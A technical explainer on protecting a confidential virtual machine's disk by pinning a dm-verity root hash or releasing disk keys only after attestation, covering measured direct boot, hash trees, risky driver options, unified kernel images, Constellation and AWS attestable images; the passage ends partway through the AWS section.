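# Binding the root filesystem of a confidential virtual machine to its launch measurement: dm-verity and attested disk unlocking

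## Why a launch measurement leaves the disk out

A confidential virtual machine (a confidential VM, or guest) is a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the computer that runs it. On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among many virtual ones, can read and write all of a customer's memory, so the customer has to rely on the operator's staff vetting and audits. In a confidential VM, the processor keeps the encryption key from the hypervisor. AMD sells this feature as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what cloud providers offer, reports that the German certification body gematik requires such hardware for electronic patient records. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes how AI services can use it to protect users' prompts and the model's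 weights (its learned numbers).

A confidential virtual machine's memory is encrypted, but nearly all the software it runs sits on a disk controlled by the party the customer does not trust. Linux offers two ways to extend trust to the disk. With dm-verity, the kernel checks every block it reads from a read-only disk against a hash fixed in advance. With attested disk unlocking, the owner encrypts the disk and releases the key only after the guest proves what software it started with. Both depend on the launch measurement, a hash of the guest's initial memory and processor state.

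### The guest and its host

Red Hat (2025) describes the trust model as an inversion of the usual one, because the workload is trusted and the host is not. "Host" here means the hypervisor, its operator and the storage behind it. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a hostile hypervisor can read and write any host memory, choose which physical pages back the guest's memory, pause or snapshot the guest, and control every device the guest communicates with.

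The hardware protects a guest's memory from most attacks by the hypervisor. The hypervisor can read only ciphertext, and if it substitutes a page, remaps an address or restores old contents, the processor raises a fault that the guest can catch. This protection does not extend to devices. Asad and colleagues note that a guest generally cannot validate a device's response directly, because the host controls that response. Software therefore has to protect the disk's contents.

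Some threats lie outside the model. The host can refuse to run the guest or delete its disk. Side channels such as cache timing remain a risk, invasive physical attacks on the chip are out of scope, and a bug in the guest's software is as exploitable as anywhere else.

### What the processor hashes at launch

Before an SEV-SNP guest executes its first instruction, the host loads the starting contents of its memory through the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate core on the same chip with its own firmware. AMD's specification for that firmware defines the launch measurement exactly. The digest starts at zero. For each 4 KB page the firmware fills in a 112-byte structure and hashes it, and the result replaces the old digest:

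DIGEST_NEW = SHA-384(DIGEST_CUR ‖ SHA-384(page contents) ‖ length ‖ page type and flags ‖ permissions ‖ guest address)

The sign ‖ means that the fields follow one another in the structure. Each digest goes into the next, so the final value changes if any byte changes, if a page is loaded at another address, or if two pages are loaded in a different order. The firmware measures the initial processor registers as a separate page. For a few page types, it records the address but not the contents. One of these is the page where the firmware puts fresh random keys for the guest, which would otherwise make the digest different at every launch.

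The digest is final once the host issues the command that finishes the launch. The running guest can then request an attestation report, which contains the digest and carries a signature traceable to AMD. The guest may add 64 bytes of its own, typically a random number from the verifier (whoever checks the report), to show that the report is fresh. The verifier computes the expected digest from its own copies of the files and compares it with the one in the report. A match identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, since, as Asad and colleagues point out, an image with a backdoor also gets a valid measurement.

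Intel TDX divides the same job between two kinds of register. The MRTD records the initial state, which covers the early firmware, and cannot change after launch. Four runtime registers accept further hashes as the guest boots. In its audit of dstack, a system built on TDX, zkSecurity describes how hashes of the kernel, the initramfs and the command line go into the runtime registers.

### From firmware to root filesystem

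A Linux guest first runs its firmware, usually OVMF, which is open source and plays the role of a PC's BIOS. The firmware loads the Linux kernel and passes it the kernel command line, a string of text parameters that can name the disk to mount and the first program to run. The kernel comes with an initramfs (also called an initrd), a small in-memory filesystem containing the drivers, scripts and tools that find and mount the real root filesystem. The initramfs finally switches to that filesystem and starts the programs there, and from then on the guest runs from disk.

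Eisoldt and colleagues write that the SEV-SNP launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware. *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement*, by the IBM engineers Murik and Franke, describes how a host could exploit this. QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machine on the host, passed the kernel, initramfs and command line to the firmware through a virtual device after launch, so none of them was in memory when the secure processor hashed it. A host could therefore start QEMU with a malicious kernel. The owner would see the correct measurement of genuine OVMF firmware and approve the launch, and the firmware would then load the malicious kernel.

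OVMF adopted measured direct boot in July 2021. QEMU hashes the kernel, the initramfs and the command line and puts the hashes into a table in the guest's initial memory, which is included in the launch measurement. A later change, QEMU's *i386/sev* patch for SEV-SNP, places the table in a single measured 4 KB page. Once running, the firmware copies each component into encrypted memory, hashes the copy, compares the result with the table and stops the boot if they differ. It copies each component before hashing it because the host could otherwise change the component between the check and the use.

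Holmes, Waterman and Williams (2024), in *SEVeriFast*, go through the ways a host might try to cheat this scheme:

- It can supply the right hashes and then the wrong kernel. The guest's own check catches that.
- It can supply hashes that match the wrong kernel, but these change the launch measurement, so the verifier sees a mismatch.
- It can load firmware that skips the check. The firmware is in the measurement too, so the verifier again sees a mismatch.

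The scheme needs firmware built for it. The hosting provider VPSBG uses a separate OVMF image for its measured guests because the default firmware in the virtualisation platform Proxmox does not support this launch path.

With measured direct boot, the launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the initramfs and the command line. Its coverage ends when the initramfs mounts the root filesystem. According to Asad and colleagues, it excludes filesystems mounted from disk, code that the guest downloads, and anything that changes at runtime.

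On some clouds, the hardware measurement given to the customer covers less of the boot, and software records the rest. Kulke (2024), in *Building Trust into OS images for Confidential Containers*, explains that a guest on Microsoft's Azure fetches its hardware evidence before it loads the kernel and initramfs. These later stages are recorded by a virtual TPM, a program that does the work of a TPM security chip for the guest. Software can only extend a TPM's platform configuration registers (PCRs). Extending a register replaces its value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement, so the final value depends on every measurement and their order. A TPM can also seal a secret, releasing it only when chosen PCRs hold given values. None of this stops bad code from starting. *TPMSpy* (2026) explains that *measured* boot collects evidence for a remote party to judge later, whereas *verified*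 boot halts on a bad signature. A physical TPM keeps its permanent state inside the chip, but Eisoldt and colleagues note that a virtual TPM typically keeps it in a file on the host, which is often encrypted but has no inherent protection against tampering or replacement with an older copy.

### Megabytes measured, gigabytes not

The measured stages are small. VPSBG's firmware files are labeled 4M, for about four megabytes. *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2023) used a 59 MiB Linux guest made up of a kernel and its memory-resident filesystem. That was an embedded system, and a server's initramfs can be larger, but both are on the order of tens of megabytes.

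The disk can be much larger. Edgeless Systems, which makes a confidential version of the container platform Kubernetes, cut its operating system image from 10 GB to 600 MB and presented that as an achievement. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models from confidential VMs, packaged the model weights of Gemma 3 270M at 549 MB, GPT-OSS-120B at 183 GB and Kimi K2 at 554 GB. The Kimi K2 weights are more than eight thousand times the combined size of the firmware, kernel and initramfs given above.

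The launch measurement could cover the whole system if everything were packed into the initramfs. Kulke considers this workable for a minimal container host, but it can use about twice the initramfs's size in memory, because the compressed original stays in RAM next to the unpacked files. That makes it impractical for 554 GB of weights. Hashing at launch is also slow, because the secure processor is a low-powered core. Holmes and colleagues found that a stripped-down virtual machine normally booted in about 40 milliseconds on their hardware, and that having the secure processor hash and encrypt just a kernel added up to two orders of magnitude more time than that.

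### What the host can do to a disk

Even if speed and memory limits were overcome, a launch-time hash of the whole disk would not be enough, because the host still controls the disk afterwards. Once the secure processor has hashed a page of memory, the hardware prevents the host from changing it undetected. Disk blocks have no such protection. The guest may read a block hours after boot, and the host could change it before then or between two reads.

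A host that controls the storage has four moves, and all of them are open to it before boot and while the guest runs.

The host can read the disk, so any password or private key stored there unencrypted is exposed. *SNPGuard* (Wilke and Scopelliti, 2024) describes a tool for preparing SEV-SNP guests. If an image will be left unencrypted, the tool deletes its SSH host keys for this reason. A server uses these keys to prove its identity to people who log in. The guest generates new ones during boot and keeps them in its protected memory.

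The host can alter the disk, for example by replacing the program that answers users' requests with one that also copies each request to an outside address. The firmware, kernel, initramfs and command line don't change, so the launch measurement stays the same and the verifier approves the altered guest.

The host can swap the disk for another. When the disk holds model weights, the swap need not look like an attack. Tinfoil raises the possibility that a provider quietly serves a quantized model, whose weights are rounded to save memory, instead of the published one.

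Finally, it can restore an old copy of a single block or of the entire disk, which is called a replay. Replays are the hardest of the four to catch because everything on the old copy was once genuine. A restored disk might bring back a program with a vulnerability that the owner has since patched, or a user list that includes someone who has since lost access.

Signing the files and checking the signature once at startup is not enough, because a malicious hypervisor can tamper with the disk after the check has passed. Tinfoil rejected this approach for model weights for that reason. The guest must either verify every read or copy the data into its protected memory before checking it.

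### A small program and a value for it to enforce

In measured direct boot, the launch measurement includes a hash of the kernel, rather than the kernel itself, and firmware that rejects any kernel that doesn't match the hash. The remedies for the disk use the same method one stage later and for far more data. The launch measurement covers a small program and a value that the program enforces on whatever it loads afterwards. This program can be the kernel and initramfs, which the measurement already covers. The verifier then learns at launch what the guest will later accept from the disk, before the disk has been read.

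If the root filesystem holds no secrets, a hash can bind it to the launch measurement, and Wilke and Scopelliti use this method for such guests. The owner computes a root hash over the whole disk and puts it on the kernel command line. The root hash is the top of a hash tree, which lets the guest check blocks one at a time. The initramfs sets up dm-verity with the root hash, and a read of an altered block fails. The guest boots without interruption, and the owner can request an attestation report at any time afterwards.

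Secret data needs a decryption key, which cannot go on the command line because the host supplies the command line and can read it. The owner instead encrypts the disk, gives the host the ciphertext and withholds the key. During boot, the measured initramfs requests the key and waits for it. The owner sends it over an encrypted channel only if the attestation report shows the expected measurement. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* applies this to AI models: the weights stay encrypted outside the guest, and any change to the boot chain changes the measurement and therefore the keys that the guest can obtain. A company with private weights can also pin their hash so that its customers know the model has not changed, while encrypting the same disk so that the host cannot copy the model.

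These arrangements differ in whether the data is secret from the host, whether it is unaltered, whether it is current rather than an old copy, and whether an outside verifier can tell from the report alone what the guest has on its disk. Each later technique has to address all four questions.

A pinned root hash doesn't keep the disk's contents secret. As long as the disk is read-only, it does protect against altered blocks, replayed sectors and a restored older copy of the disk, since an older version has a different root hash and therefore a different measurement, which the verifier can reject. Encrypting the disk and withholding the key provides secrecy, but ordinary disk encryption does not by itself detect a changed block. Adding a check value to each sector helps detect alteration but not replay, because an old sector comes with an old check value that still matches. Tinfoil's *Backend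 infrastructure* page says the company's encrypted volumes have integrity protection, but no protection against replayed sectors or a restored older copy of the disk. The volumes' contents are also not part of the attestation measurement, so the report shows an outsider which program requested the key but nothing about the data it unlocked.

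## How dm-verity checks every read against one hash

dm-verity uses a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, so that a guest can check any block of a disk against one pinned 32-byte root hash, even if the disk holds hundreds of gigabytes. It hashes each block, stores the list of hashes on the disk, hashes that list in blocks, and repeats until a single hash remains. One hash over the whole disk would be just as short, but the guest would have to read the entire disk to check any part of it. A list with one hash per block would let the guest check blocks individually, but for a large disk the list runs to gigabytes. That is too much for a kernel command line, and the host could edit the list undetected if it were stored on the disk with no hash protecting it.

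### Building the tree

The owner builds the tree once, after finishing the disk image, usually with the command-line tool veritysetup. The tool cuts the disk into data blocks of 4,096 bytes and computes a 32-byte SHA-256 digest of each. Since 4,096 / 32 = 128, it can pack 128 digests into one hash block of the same size. It then hashes every hash block, packs those digests 128 at a time into the next level up, and repeats this until one block is left. The digest of that top block is the root hash:

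digest of a data block = SHA-256(salt ‖ 4,096 bytes of data)

digest of a hash block = SHA-256(salt ‖ up to 128 digests, padded with zeros)

root hash = SHA-256(salt ‖ top hash block)

The salt is a string that goes into every hash in the tree. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, the current format puts it before the data, while the original format, from Google's ChromeOS, put it after. The salt is not secret. Disks with the same content but different salts get unrelated trees, so an attacker can't prepare hash collisions in advance and use them against many disks. Anyone who rebuilds an image to check a published root hash needs the same salt, or every digest will differ.

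The tree takes up little space. The lowest level of hashes is 1/128 the size of the data, the level above it 1/128 of that, and so on:

1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.79%

ArchWiki's *dm-verity* guide recommends a hash partition of 8–10% of the root partition's size, which is at least ten times what the default settings need.

The 554 GB of Kimi K2 weights mentioned earlier make a useful worked example. A disk of that size needs four levels of hash blocks:

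| Level | Blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 135,253,907 | 554 GB |
| First (lowest) hash level | 1,056,672 | 4.33 GB |
| Second | 8,256 | 33.8 MB |
| Third | 65 | 266 kB |
| Fourth (top) | 1 | 4,096 bytes |

The hashes take up about 4.4 GB, but the root hash is still 32 bytes. Four levels of hashes are enough for any disk up to about 1.1 TB, and a fifth raises the limit to about 141 TB.

None of the 4.4 GB needs protection. The hash blocks can sit on the same host-controlled disk as the data, because changing one changes its digest, which then no longer matches the digest stored in the level above. Only the root hash has to come from somewhere the host can't alter, because, in the kernel documentation's words, "there is no other authenticity beyond this point".

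### Following one read

Suppose a program in the guest opens a file that is not yet in memory, and the filesystem requests data block 100,000,050 of the example disk, counting from zero. The driver handles the request as follows, according to its source code (Patocka's *dm verity target*, 2012, with later revisions).

1. The driver rejects the request outright if it is a write or reaches past the last data block. Otherwise it forwards the read to the disk and starts fetching the hash blocks it is likely to need.
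2. The host returns 4,096 bytes. An ordinary virtual disk can't write into the guest's encrypted memory, so the bytes arrive in a shared buffer and Linux copies them into private memory before dm-verity looks at them. The host can no longer change the copy.
3. The driver works out where the expected digest is. Dividing 100,000,050 by 128 gives 781,250 with remainder 50, so the digest occupies slot 50 of hash block 781,250 on the lowest level. If that hash block is already in memory and marked as verified, the driver takes the digest from it and goes straight to step 5.
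4. If not, the driver starts from the root hash and works downward. It checks the top hash block against the root hash and takes the digest in slot 47. With that digest it checks block 47 on the third level, whose slot 87 leads to block 6,103 on the second level, whose slot 66 leads to block 781,250 on the lowest. It skips the hashing for any block on this path that it has already verified.
5. The driver hashes the salt and the data block and compares the result with the expected digest. If they match, the program gets its data.

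If they don't match, the driver reads the block once more into a separate buffer and hashes it again. It can then try to repair the block if the owner has stored error-correction data. A block that still fails counts as corrupted, and by default the read returns an I/O error.

With nothing in memory, this read requires five hashes over 20 KB in total. The next 77 blocks of the file need one hash each if they are consecutive on disk, because their digests are in the same lowest-level hash block. Keeping the top three levels in memory takes about 34 MB, so even scattered reads usually need just one extra block from the disk. The later section on model weights gives measured loading times.

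The driver uses the block number to choose which digest in the tree to check against. If the host returns a genuine block from elsewhere on the same disk, the check therefore fails unless the two blocks have identical content. An old version of the right block also fails, because the tree contains only the current version's digest.

### Pages in memory and pages read again

After a block passes the check, Linux keeps it in the page cache, the part of memory that holds recently used file contents. Later reads of that block come from the cache without another dm-verity check. This is safe in a confidential VM because the processor encrypts and protects the memory that holds the cached page.

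When memory runs short, Linux discards cached pages of read-only files, since it can read them from the disk again. The host may return different data the second time, and the guest no longer has the earlier copy to compare it with, so dm-verity has to hash the block again.

The driver also has to verify a hash block again if Linux drops it from memory and later reloads it. Patocka's code attaches a flag to each hash block it holds in memory. The flag starts at zero when the driver allocates the buffer, and the driver sets it to one after a successful check. A reloaded block gets a new buffer, so its flag starts at zero again.

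### Options that matter against a live host

dm-verity began as protection for devices whose attacker has a limited opportunity, such as a laptop that someone tampers with while it is switched off. Some of its options make sense there and are dangerous on a disk that the attacker is serving at that moment.

With the `check_at_most_once` option, the driver keeps a bitmap with one bit per data block (about 17 MB for the example disk) and sets the bit when the block first passes. Later reads of that block skip the hash. The documentation describes the option as a way to reduce overhead on systems short of memory or processing power, and warns that it detects only offline tampering with the data, not online tampering. A hostile host can exploit this without breaking any cryptography. It serves every block correctly the first time, waits until the guest evicts a page, and sends altered content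 when the guest asks again. The guest accepts the altered content because, unlike the flag on hash blocks, the bit stays set after the page is evicted. The launch measurement and the root hash remain correct throughout the attack. A confidential VM should never use this option, and a verifier who knows the expected root hash still needs to know that the measured boot files don't enable it.

The `ignore_corruption` option removes the protection altogether. The driver still computes the hashes, but on a mismatch it logs a message and returns the altered data to the program. After a hundred such errors it stops logging them, although the device's status still shows that corruption has occurred.

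When a block fails verification in the default mode, the current dm-verity driver returns an I/O error instead of the data, according to its source code and Debian's *veritysetup* manual. ArchWiki says that without further options dm-verity only prints an error and doesn't prevent untrusted code from running, which is wrong for the current driver.

The remaining choice is what the guest should do after a mismatch:

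| Setting | Effect of a corrupted block | Drawback against a hostile host |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The read fails and the guest keeps running | The host can make chosen files unreadable |
| `restart_on_corruption` | The guest reboots | The guest may reboot in a loop |
| `panic_on_corruption` | The kernel stops with a panic | One bad block takes the service down |

All three responses to corruption keep altered data from programs, but they differ in how much control the host has over a guest that keeps running. Under the default, a host that can read the disk can find one file and corrupt its blocks while leaving everything else working. If a program treats an unreadable list of revoked users as an empty list, the host has changed its behavior without getting any altered data past the check. A restart or a panic prevents this but reduces availability, which a confidential VM doesn't protect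 anyway. For a guest that handles secrets, a panic is usually the better choice. According to the documentation, the restart option needs user-space support to avoid endless restart loops.

A panic on corruption isn't enough by itself, because the host can answer a read with an I/O error, which leaves no data to hash. Linux has separate options for this case, `restart_on_error` and `panic_on_error`. A hash mismatch doesn't trigger them, so a guest that should stop in either case needs both a corruption option and an error option. In veritysetup, `--error-as-corruption` makes I/O errors get the same treatment as corruption. Even then, the host can leave a request unanswered, and the program waits.

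Two other options are safe, although they may look risky. With `ignore_zero_blocks`, the driver skips the check on any block whose expected digest is that of an all-zero block, and returns zeros whatever the disk contains. Zeros are the correct contents because the expected digest comes from the hash tree. Error correction repairs damaged blocks using additional data from the disk. The host could tamper with that data too, but the driver accepts a repaired block only if it matches the hash.

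### What the header decides

The root hash is not the only thing the driver needs. Someone has to tell it the hash algorithm, the block sizes, the number of data blocks, the position of the hash tree and the salt. The documentation's example for a 1 GiB disk looks like this:

`0 2097152 verity 1 /dev/sda1 /dev/sda2 4096 4096 262144 1 sha256 <root hash> <salt>`

Here 262,144 is the number of data blocks, and the two device names are the data disk and the hash disk. Whoever sets up the device passes these values to the kernel. veritysetup also stores most of them in a 512-byte header in front of the hash tree, so an administrator normally needs to supply only the devices and the root hash. The kernel never reads that header. According to the documentation, a user-space tool should verify the header's integrity.

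The usual tool, veritysetup, doesn't authenticate the header it reads. Its function for reading the header, in cryptsetup's *verity.c* (2012), takes seven values: the format version of the hashes, the algorithm, the data block size, the hash block size, the number of data blocks, the salt and an identifier for the disk. It checks that each is well formed. The header must begin with the word "verity", the algorithm must be one the tool supports, and the salt can't exceed 256 bytes. But the header contains no hash of itself, and the root hash covers only the tree below it. A host can therefore write any header that passes these checks.

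For most fields this achieves little. With a different salt or algorithm, the digest of the top hash block no longer equals the root hash, and every read fails. But a change to the number of data blocks can go undetected, because no hash in the tree includes it. If the host lowers it in the example from 135 million to 100 million and rearranges the hash blocks to match, the tree still has four levels and the same top block. Reads of the remaining blocks all pass, even though the last quarter of the disk is missing.

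Changing the number of levels can make the driver treat hash blocks as data blocks, or the reverse. It applies the same hash function to both, so only the number of levels determines which is which. With a count of 65 data blocks, the tree would have a single level, and the 65 hash blocks of the third level would pass as the disk's data. The mount would fail because the guest would read digests instead of a filesystem. With a count large enough to add a fifth level, the driver would read the real data blocks as hash blocks. To exploit that, an attacker would need to have planted digests of other content at the right places in the original image, including its first bytes. An ordinary filesystem image rules this out. The host can therefore only deny service, which it can do anyway, but this limit depends on the image's layout rather than on any check of the header.

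Owners can avoid the question by fixing every parameter along with the root hash. According to the documentation, an owner can omit the header and pass all the parameters on a verified kernel command line with the `dm-mod.create=` option. *FIT dm-verity Boot Parameters* describes a boot loader that does this. The image-building tool computes the digest, the salt, the number of data blocks and the start of the hash tree, and the boot loader adds the resulting option to the command line. veritysetup offers `--no-superblock`, which requires whoever opens the disk to repeat the settings used to format it.

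cryptsetup has one more habit that matters to anyone writing an initramfs. After setting up the device, it asks the kernel whether dm-verity has already found corruption. If so, it logs an error and still returns success. A boot script that looks only at the exit code will carry on. In the default mode the corrupted reads fail all the same, but the script can't take a successful setup as evidence that the disk is intact. Setup doesn't normally read the whole disk either: cryptsetup goes through all the data in advance only if the caller requests it.

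### Hashing files instead of disks

The related Linux feature fs-verity protects individual files. When a program enables it on a file, the filesystem builds a hash tree, stores it alongside the file's data and makes the file read-only. According to the Linux kernel's fs-verity documentation, the ext4, f2fs and btrfs filesystems support the feature, and reads of corrupted data fail, as they do under dm-verity. The file's digest is a hash of data that includes the tree's root hash.

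fs-verity computes this digest but doesn't decide whether it is the right one. That falls to a trusted program, or to a kernel policy system such as IMA or IPE, which can accept or reject files by digest or signature. Nor does a file's digest cover the file's name, its permissions or its place in the directory tree. A host that can write to the filesystem could swap two genuine files or remove one. dm-verity avoids this because it works below the filesystem, where names and directories are just more blocks.

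One way around the problem is to put an entire root filesystem into one image file and protect that file. The patch series *init: boot image-based systems without an initramfs* (Eric Curtin, July 2026) proposed that the Linux kernel mount such an image by itself. The command line would specify an ordinary filesystem (the "carrier"), the path of the image file on it, and the file's expected fs-verity digest, given in the parameter `rootimageverity=`. The kernel would compare the expected digest with the file's actual digest and panic if they differed. Curtin wanted to keep several system images on one partition, switch between them for updates, and save the time that an initramfs takes at boot. If the command line is measured, this would bind the root filesystem to the launch measurement much as a dm-verity root hash does.

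Christian Brauner (2026), who maintains the kernel's common filesystem layer, raised several objections in a reply under the same title. The first version checked the digest of an opened file and then mounted the image by its path, which might not lead to the same file. The digest also covered only the main image, although the erofs filesystem can use additional devices. Curtin's second version, posted the same day, fixed the first flaw by mounting the file it had checked, and avoided the second by refusing to boot if the command line named extra devices.

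Brauner's most serious objection remained that, to reach the image file, the kernel has to mount the carrier and interpret its directories and tables before verifying anything. Filesystem code is large, and a bug in it could give whoever wrote the carrier control of the kernel. Curtin compared this to dm-verity's need for a trusted block layer underneath and suggested placing the image on a carrier that is already protected. Brauner rejected the comparison because dm-verity reads opaque sectors, whereas in this design the kernel interprets structures that an attacker can write. He added that an owner who could protect the carrier with dm-verity could protect the root filesystem that way directly and wouldn't need the new feature.

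For a confidential VM, Brauner's argument is stronger. The carrier would be on the host's disk, so the hostile party would be writing the structures that the kernel interprets first. dm-verity passes a block to the filesystem code only after verifying it.

In the same thread, Colin Walters (2026) asked for benchmarks showing that skipping the initramfs saves enough time to matter. He preferred a very small initramfs, containing a single program and packed with the kernel in a unified kernel image. Brauner had pointed to the same alternative. The last known messages in the thread date from 30 July 2026, and there is no sign since then of a third version or a merge into the kernel.

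## Getting the root hash into the measurement

A root hash protects a disk only if the host can't replace it with the hash of a different disk. The launch measurement prevents this when it covers the root hash, usually as part of the kernel command line. The owner has to build the image in a fixed order to include the hash, and the verifier has to check that nothing else in the boot process can undo this protection.

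### The build order

1. Freeze the filesystem. The owner installs all the software, deletes anything secret and makes no further changes.
2. Compute the root hash with veritysetup, which also writes the hash tree to the disk.
3. Write the root hash into the kernel command line.
4. Build the boot image from the kernel, the initramfs and the command line.
5. Compute the expected measurement from the firmware and the boot image, and give it to the verifier.

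Each step needs the result of the previous one, so the order can't change. Any write to the filesystem after step 2 makes the root hash wrong. Even mounting a disk in the common ext4 format in writable mode causes such a write, because Linux updates the mount time stored on the disk. Amazon Web Services (AWS) avoids accidental writes by using erofs, a filesystem format that is always read-only.

The root filesystem also can't contain its own root hash, the boot image that carries the hash, or the expected measurement, because adding any of them would change the hash. The boot image therefore goes on a separate small partition. In AWS's *Build the sample Amazon Linux 2023 image description*, a script mounts the finished disk image, finds the boot image on it, and writes the expected measurements to a file outside the image.

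Step 5 doesn't require a confidential VM. For SEV-SNP, the open-source tool *sev-snp-measure* calculates the launch measurement from copies of the boot files and a few settings, including the number and type of virtual processors. The processor type matters because QEMU puts that type's signature in one of the initial registers, which the secure processor also measures. One disk image can therefore have several correct measurements, and the verifier needs the right one for each configuration.

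On clouds that record the later boot stages in a virtual TPM, the owner can start the image on a trusted machine with a software TPM and read the registers. Kulke did this and then booted the same image in a confidential VM on Azure. Of the twelve registers he compared, PCRs 3, 8, 9 and 11 matched, and the rest differed because Azure used different early boot software. The useful matches were PCR 9, which covers the initramfs, and PCR 11, which covers the kernel, initramfs and command line.

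### What one changed file changes

Kulke also shows what happens when someone edits a protected disk. He made a 100 MB disk holding a file with the word "CoCo", computed the root hash, and then changed the first letter to a D directly on the disk. When he tried to read the file, Linux returned an I/O error and logged that data block 24,576 was corrupted.

Suppose instead that the owner makes the same edit on purpose and rebuilds the image. The disk has 25,600 data blocks, so its tree has 203 hash blocks on three levels. The new letter changes the digest of one data block, which changes one hash block on each level and therefore the root hash. The new root hash changes the command line, which changes the boot image and the launch measurement. The firmware, the kernel, the initramfs and the other 200 hash blocks stay the same.

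A verifier that checks for the old measurement will reject the rebuilt guest. The new measurement doesn't show whether the owner changed one letter or replaced the whole operating system.

### Where the root hash can sit

In measured direct boot, the owner puts the root hash on the command line that QEMU passes to the guest, and the launch measurement covers a hash of the complete string. The owner can move to a new disk image by changing that string, without rebuilding the kernel or initramfs. The host can't add a parameter without changing the measurement. Switching the hashing off also changes the measurement, because QEMU then fills the page reserved for the hashes with zeros. However, the host has to support this kind of launch. Wilke and Scopelliti found in 2024 that AWS, Azure and Google Cloud didn't let customers run their own firmware, so their tool didn't fully work there.

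A unified kernel image (UKI) packs the kernel, initramfs and command line into one file that the firmware can start like any other boot program. The usual format comes from systemd, the project whose software starts and manages services on most Linux systems. A small program in the file, the stub, runs first and hands the other parts to the kernel. One hash over the file fixes everything in it, including the root hash. Where that hash goes depends on the platform:

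- On SEV-SNP, the hosting provider in Onidel's *AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification* boots the UKI directly, and QEMU puts its hash in the measured page.
- On TDX, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, record the UKI in the runtime register RTMR[1].
- With a TPM, the firmware records the whole file in PCR 4, and the stub records its parts in PCR 11.

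The owner can also write the root hash into the initramfs, as a constant in the script that mounts the disk. If the script doesn't look for a hash on the command line, no boot parameter can supply a competing one. The command line still needs to be measured, because a boot parameter can, without altering the kernel file, change security features, mount options or the first program that runs (Arko and Asad, *Kettle*, 2026).

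The last place is a signed add-on, a small file next to the UKI whose parameters the stub appends to the command line. This lets an owner use one UKI with several root filesystems, each with an add-on carrying its hash. The stub checks the signature only if Secure Boot is on. Secure Boot is the firmware feature that only starts files signed with an accepted key. The stub loads add-ons in order of file name, but the signature doesn't cover the name, so anyone who can write to the boot partition can reorder the parameters by renaming files. An add-on can also introduce new programs through a second initramfs. systemd recommends using an attestation service to check PCR 12, which records add-ons.

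| Place of the root hash | Where the verifier sees it | What a new disk image requires |
|---|---|---|
| Command line at direct boot | Launch measurement | A new command line |
| UKI | Launch measurement, RTMR[1], or PCRs 4 and 11 | A new UKI |
| Initramfs | Wherever the platform records the initramfs | A new initramfs |
| Signed add-on | PCR 12 | A new signed add-on |

The add-on is the weakest choice for a guest that should accept only one disk, because it gives the verifier another register to check and adds no protection beyond what a UKI provides.

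### How systemd turns a hash into a disk

A root hash on the command line has no effect until a program in the initramfs acts on it. In many images that program is systemd's verity generator, which reads the hash from `roothash=` if it covers the entire root filesystem, or from `usrhash=` if it covers only `/usr`, where modern distributions keep their programs and libraries.

The command line doesn't have to say which disk to use. According to systemd's manual, the generator looks for a data partition whose identifier is the first 128 bits of the root hash and a hash partition whose identifier is the last 128 bits. For the disk in Kulke's example, these would be:

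`roothash=ad86ff8492be2ee204cb54d70c84412c2dc89cefd34e263184f4e00295a412f3`

data partition: `ad86ff84-92be-2ee2-04cb-54d70c84412c`

hash partition: `2dc89cef-d34e-2631-84f4-e00295a412f3`

The identifiers only help systemd find the partitions. A host can give any partition the expected identifier, but dm-verity checks the data against the full root hash, and reads fail if the contents don't match. An owner can also specify the partitions explicitly. The `systemd.verity_root_options=` parameter can set the salt, the number of data blocks and the other values that veritysetup would otherwise read from the unprotected header.

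`usrhash=` suits systems that need a writable root filesystem, but it covers only `/usr`, not the configuration in `/etc` that determines which services start and with what settings. A host that can write to `/etc` can make genuine programs do harmful things or add its own service. A guest that uses `usrhash=` therefore has to create the rest of its root filesystem in protected memory at each boot, or protect it in some other way.

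The same generator accepts parameters that undo the protection. `systemd.verity=no` disables it entirely, and the options parameter accepts `ignore-corruption` and `check-at-most-once`. A command line can therefore contain the correct root hash and still not protect the disk.

### Constellation

Constellation, the Kubernetes product from Edgeless Systems, puts the root hash in a UKI. According to the company's *Constellation images*, the firmware is measured automatically when a confidential VM starts, and each stage then measures the next before running it. The initramfs takes the root hash from the measured command line, and the kernel panics if the guest later reads an altered block.

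Earlier versions of Constellation used Fedora CoreOS with the GRUB boot loader, which loaded and measured the kernel, initramfs and command line separately. Edgeless Systems had written its own additions to the initramfs to handle dm-verity. In version 2.2.0, it switched to mkosi, an image-building tool that sets up dm-verity and creates the UKI itself. Poll reports in *Constellation 💖 mkosi* that the change also cut the number of software packages from about 400 to about 200. With a UKI, the verifier has to account for one boot file instead of three, and a smaller image contains less code that could have a vulnerability.

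The root hash doesn't cover everything a Constellation node runs. A program on the read-only disk downloads the Kubernetes components during setup, verifies them and stores them on a separate encrypted disk. The measurement identifies this program, but the user's configuration determines the Kubernetes version.

### AWS attestable images and the December 2025 advisory

AWS calls its version an attestable AMI, after the Amazon Machine Images from which customers start virtual machines. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* describes a read-only erofs root filesystem whose dm-verity root hash is on the kernel command line, which is part of a UKI. Changes to files stay in memory and are lost at the next restart. The sample image also has no SSH, serial console or other means of logging in.

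According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the attestation document comes from NitroTPM, a virtual TPM, and the Nitro Hypervisor signs it. PCRs 0 and 1, which would normally cover the early firmware, always hold constant values so that AWS can update that code. Relying on the document therefore requires trusting AWS, the operator of the host, whereas a confidential VM's SEV-SNP report carries a signature traceable to the processor's maker. The document can help protect the data against administrators of the customer's own account, who are the attackers in the advisory, but not against AWS.

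AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) can release a decryption key only to an instance whose PCRs match a policy. To write the policy, the owner runs AWS's tool nitro-tpm-pcr-compute, which calculates the expected values from the UKI. Lib.rs' *NitroTPM PCR Compute* (2025) dates version 1.0.0 to 22 October 2025. That version left out PCR 12, where the stub records any command line it receives from outside the UKI.

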